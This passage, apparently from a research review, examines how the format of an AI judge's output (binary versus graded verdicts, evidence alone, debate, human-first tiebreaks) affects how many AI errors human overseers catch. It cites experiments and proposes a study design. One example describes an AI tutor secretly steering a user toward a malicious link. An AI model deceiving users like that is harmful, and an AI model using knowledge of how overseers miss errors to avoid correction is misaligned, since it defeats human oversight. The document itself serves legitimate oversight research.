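| Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| The full probability | 72.3% |

Raters were as accurate overall with three levels of confidence as with a full percentage. With this many participants, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 1.4 percentage points, so a large advantage for either version is unlikely. But the study didn't test a two-level version, and people saw percentages rather than labels such as "likely false". Overall accuracy could also hide a difference in how many of the AI's errors people caught.

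People in this study also gave the AI too little weight. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. This underweighting is consistent with the over-reliance at Google DeepMind. There, the harm appeared on sentences where the judge's confidence was low and people were more accurate than it was.

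In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) compared binary signals with a full score in a loan-approval experiment. They asked 149 loan specialists to decide whether applicants would repay on time. An AI estimated the chance of repayment from 0 to 100. Each specialist made ten decisions with the full score, ten without AI, and ten with each of three messages that showed only whether the score was above a certain threshold.

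| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI signal | 67.8% |
| Full score, 0–100 | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The binary signal beat the full score by 4 percentage points when the threshold was 50, but at other thresholds it was about as good as no AI. This matches the main lesson of the alarm studies, that a badly placed threshold can make a binary signal look worse than it needs to.

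The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so always following it at a threshold of 50 would have given 82% accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong say the binary signal helped because it brought people's decisions closer to that policy. But people oversee an AI judge partly to catch its mistakes, and a format that makes them follow the judge more often could raise overall accuracy while reducing the number of mistakes they catch.

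### A direct test of granularity

A direct test would keep the judge, the claims and the judge's findings the same, and change only how finely the judge reported them. Careful checkers would first give each claim a reference grade on a six-point scale of truth. The judge would then rate each claim once on the same scale. The researchers would merge those ratings into shorter scales, because asking the judge again for a binary verdict would change its answers as well as their level of detail.

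| Judge's stored rating | Six grades | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | False |
| 2 | Mostly false | False | False |
| 3 | More false than true | Partly true | False |
| 4 | More true than false | Partly true | True |
| 5 | Mostly true | True | True |
| 6 | True | True | True |

Half the people on each scale would also see the judge's confidence, which makes six groups. A seventh group would work without the judge, because measuring strict over-reliance requires a comparison with unaided performance. People in all seven groups would finish by either accepting the claim as it stands or rejecting it.

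An error also has to be defined the same way for every group. If claims with a reference grade of 4 or above deserve acceptance, the judge makes an error whenever its stored rating and the reference grade fall on opposite sides of that threshold. For example, if it gives a 4 to a claim that deserves a 2, the six-grade group sees "more true than false", the three-grade group "partly true" and the two-grade group "true". An overseer in any group who rejects the claim has caught the error. The researchers should also count how many correct verdicts each group overrules, since a group that overruled every verdict would catch every error.

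Confidence must also mean the same thing on every scale. The chance of picking exactly the right grade is lower with six grades than with two, so a judge using the longer scale would seem less sure simply because it has more grades to choose from. One solution is to show every group the probability that the stored rating is within one grade of the reference. Unlike the figures on Google DeepMind's doubtful sentences, these probabilities should cover the full range from unsure to nearly certain. They should appear only as percentages, so that their effect can be separated from that of a word.

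The experiment would have to be large, because only claims that the judge gets wrong count towards errors caught. If people catch 50% of errors with two grades and 55% with six, researchers need about 1,560 decisions on wrongly judged claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the judge is wrong on one claim in five and each person decides on 40 claims, that takes about 195 people per group, or nearly 1,400 in total. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so the number of people needed would be higher. The second wave at Google DeepMind had roughly 470 decisions on wrongly judged claims per group.

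Two additions would make the results easier to apply. A second binary group with a different threshold would show whether any advantage of finer grades comes from the grades themselves or from a poorly chosen threshold in the first group. Repeat sessions, with feedback on how often each grade was right, would give participants time to learn what the grades mean, as overseers who work with a judge every day can.

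## Giving overseers something other than one verdict

A designer choosing between two grades and six assumes that the overseer should see a verdict. The tests at Google DeepMind cast doubt on that assumption, because evidence without a verdict at first helped raters more than any display that included one. If seeing a verdict affects overseers more than the number of grades does, designers should decide whether to show one before they choose a scale.

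Researchers have tried showing people evidence alone, two candidate answers or two opposed arguments. They have also tried hiding the AI's answer until people have decided for themselves. None of these experiments also varied whether verdicts were graded or binary, so any comparison between that choice and the choice of what to show is indirect.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared evidence with AI explanations in a study of 80 people. Each person judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to make them hard to verify. One group of 16 saw only the claims. The second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages (nearly 1,900 words), the third an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, the fourth both of these, and the fifth two ChatGPT explanations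 arguing opposite sides. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |

People who read the explanation over-relied on it in the strict sense. Showing people passages instead avoided that harm, but 54% is little better than guessing, partly because the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for about one claim in five. Both people and ChatGPT, which worked from the same passages, made more mistakes on those claims. Withholding ChatGPT's verdict removed its influence on people but did not supply the missing evidence.

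People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that confirmed it. Newer models may make such obvious mistakes less often.

In a larger test by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. People saw the whole article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation from a second AI. The shares of right and wrong answers in the table are estimates based on the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

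| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 74% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 40% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with explanations caught only about half as many errors as people with paragraphs and were just as confident in their decisions. They did not trust the explanations more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they did trust the AI that had written the answers more.

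The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that an honest AI judge would do. Participants expected the second AI to check each answer and say whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted it to justify the answer. The second AI sometimes objected anyway, and a judge looking for errors would presumably have objected more often.

Short extracts have a weakness too, because they may not contain everything needed to check a summary. When answers were lists or summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and those with three paragraphs fell in between.

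In the study by Warren and colleagues, when the AI's verdict was wrong, people used it 35.7% of the time, and adding a written explanation made no significant difference. But fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation (55% to 57%) than when they didn't (83%). Because every group saw the verdict, the study cannot show whether hiding it would have helped.

People in that study also used the AI's verdict more often when its stated certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%). But some of the certainty figures were hard to interpret. One claim was judged "False" with 31% certainty, which would ordinarily mean the claim is probably true.

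These results partly support the view that showing a verdict matters more than its granularity. In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, replacing evidence with an explanation and verdict cut the share of AI errors that people caught by 19 and about 40 percentage points, respectively. Overall accuracy changed by less than three points in both, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the effect. Granularity might have had a similar hidden effect in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, where three levels of probability and a full percentage led to almost the same accuracy. The explanations in the Si and Irons experiments also combined a verdict with persuasive reasoning, so the verdict alone may not have caused people to catch fewer errors.

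### Two candidate answers

In the test by Xu and colleagues, showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to low-confidence questions clearly helped only when the model's main answer was right, even though a second answer should be most useful when the first is wrong.

| GPT-5-mini's main answer | Questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
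| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. When the AI's main answer was wrong, 61% still adopted its suggestion, and they were right less often than those who rejected it (22.0% against 28.9%). The people who rejected it may have known more about the question.

The suggestions helped most with long texts. On questions about full-length stories, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%, apparently because people could search the text for evidence supporting a specific answer instead of trying to remember the whole story.

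Reporting the two most likely answers tells an overseer little about a true-or-false claim, because those answers are always "true" and "false". The overseer learns only from their order and the reasons given for each. The format might work better with a longer scale, where a judge could report "mostly false or half true", but Xu and colleagues did not test graded verdicts.

They did test another alternative, in which GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to people. This helped with some factual questions that needed several separate searches, but it gave the wrong answer to all 17 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson,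 and none about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. An overseer who sees only the parts an AI has chosen may miss the most important question.

### Two opposed arguments

Researchers usually compare a debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers, with a single AI adviser. The adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer, so it is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both on claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 participants held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. Over three rounds, the AIs cited sources and participants could question them. Before and after, participants judged each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Combining the reported subgroups gives the split by whether the adviser was right.

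| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

Accuracy depends only on the true-or-false answers. The Brier score also reflects confidence, and lower scores are better. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser. Someone who reported 50% every time would score 0.25, so people's reported confidence was worse than a constant 50% after hearing one adviser and only slightly better after a debate.

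Rahman and colleagues also measured whether confidence moved towards the truth, counting confidence in a right answer as positive and in a wrong one as negative. After debates, the average shift was about +15 points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. After sessions with one adviser, it was a non-significant +6.9 for sceptics and −12.6 for the mainstream group. In the mainstream group, 22.9% of sessions with an adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

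The comparison favours debate if real judges are right much more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier experiments also found an advantage for debate by comparing it with advisers who were wrong half the time, whereas users typically review one model's answer. A 50% error rate makes more sense for testing oversight when nobody knows whether the AI is honest.

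Neither group in the COVID-19 study read the sources without an AI arguing about them, so the study cannot show that debate is better than the sources alone. In the study by Si and colleagues, showing people two opposed explanations worked no better than showing them passages. ChatGPT also revealed some answers by failing to argue for its assigned side. In the Google DeepMind study, showing two opposed arguments led to the lowest accuracy of any display.

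A more recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger debaters. Each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. As in the COVID-19 study, people chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after. Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

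But the debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, too few to be confident that the nine-point difference in final accuracy was real. Carro and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text hidden from the person deciding, but without the hidden text it did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

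### Human judgement first

Collecting the human and AI judgements separately also stops the AI's verdict from influencing the overseer. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure in which one person and the AI each decide alone. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie.

The paper applies this rule to existing data from ten collections of decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. Averaged over the collections, the rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice. But where the AI was wrong, the rule was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone.

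The rule itself explains much of this. To overturn a wrong AI answer, both people have to be right. To overturn a correct one, both have to be wrong. If each person is right with probability p, independently of the other, then

wrong AI answers caught = p²

correct AI answers kept = 1 − (1 − p)²

With p at 75%, the procedure catches 56% of wrong answers and keeps 94% of correct ones. One person working alone would catch 75% and keep 75%. The procedure therefore favours the AI's answer even though neither person has seen it, which counts as over-reliance under the stricter definition.

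The results were less favourable than this formula suggests, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who had given their own answer before seeing conflicting advice did better, keeping a correct answer 80% of the time. But when the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time.

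A team that mainly wants to catch AI errors could therefore investigate every case in which the first person disagrees with the AI, rather than let a second quick judgement settle it. That would take more effort than a tiebreak, and the paper reports disagreement rates of 22% to 49% across the ten collections.

### What withholding a verdict costs

In the study by Si and colleagues, people took 2.53 minutes per claim when they read passages of evidence and 1.01 minutes when they read an explanation. At those speeds, an overseer could check about 24 claims an hour with passages or 59 with explanations. Overseers with passages would catch a larger share of ChatGPT's errors in the claims they checked, but those with explanations would catch more errors per hour, about 4.6 against 2.8. Explanations could therefore be the better choice if unchecked claims go out with the AI's verdict.

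The faster overseer would also reject about six correct verdicts an hour, compared with about four for the slower one. Both would reject more correct verdicts than wrong ones, so accepting all of ChatGPT's verdicts would have produced fewer errors than checking them with either display. Checking was worthwhile only if a missed error did more harm than a needless rejection.

Shorter evidence takes overseers less time and effort. Participants in the study by Irons and colleagues took about eight seconds longer per answer with three paragraphs of evidence than with an explanation, and they reported a similar workload. Debate is much slower. Sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes, with or without a second AI.

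Some overseers also lack the knowledge to weigh evidence. Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of credibility. Overseers can also lack the knowledge to judge independently. In the fake hotel review data in *Beyond AI advice*, unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time, and the tiebreak procedure sometimes did worse than showing people the AI's answer with an explanation. Evidence can also make people overconfident. Si and colleagues found that people given passages were more confident than people given explanations, even when they were wrong.

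Finally, withholding a correct verdict lowers accuracy. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how often the judge is right. Suppose that showing a verdict improves people's accuracy by some gain when the judge is right and reduces it by some loss when the judge is wrong. The verdict then leads to more right decisions if the judge's accuracy is above

break-even accuracy = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

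The table applies this formula to three of the studies. The last column assumes that accepting a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

| Comparison | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even, equal harm | Break-even, triple harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation or passages (Si and colleagues) | 8 points | 19 points | 70% | 88% |
| Explanation or paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | 14 points | 40 points | 74% | 90% |
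| One adviser or debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 14 points | 33 points | 70% | 88% |

Although the tasks were very different, Google DeepMind's first comparison of evidence alone with evidence, reasoning and verdict together also gives a break-even accuracy of about 74%. The AI judge was right less often than that on the doubtful sentences, which fits the finding that raters did better without the verdict.

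These figures are rough because they depend on people responding to a more accurate judge in the same way. People might instead trust it more and miss a larger share of its errors. The debate row also depends on debate being equally accurate on the claims the adviser got right and those it got wrong.

A designer can vary the display from claim to claim. Si and colleagues suggest showing the explanation when it is likely to be right and giving priority to the passages when it is not. If the judge's confidence is well calibrated, the system could show a verdict only when confidence is above 70%, or above about 90% where missed errors are especially harmful. This would require a fine-grained confidence score, even if the overseer never saw it. Overseers would probably learn that a missing verdict meant the judge was unsure, so a binary judge would in effect have three verdicts: true, false and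 undecided.
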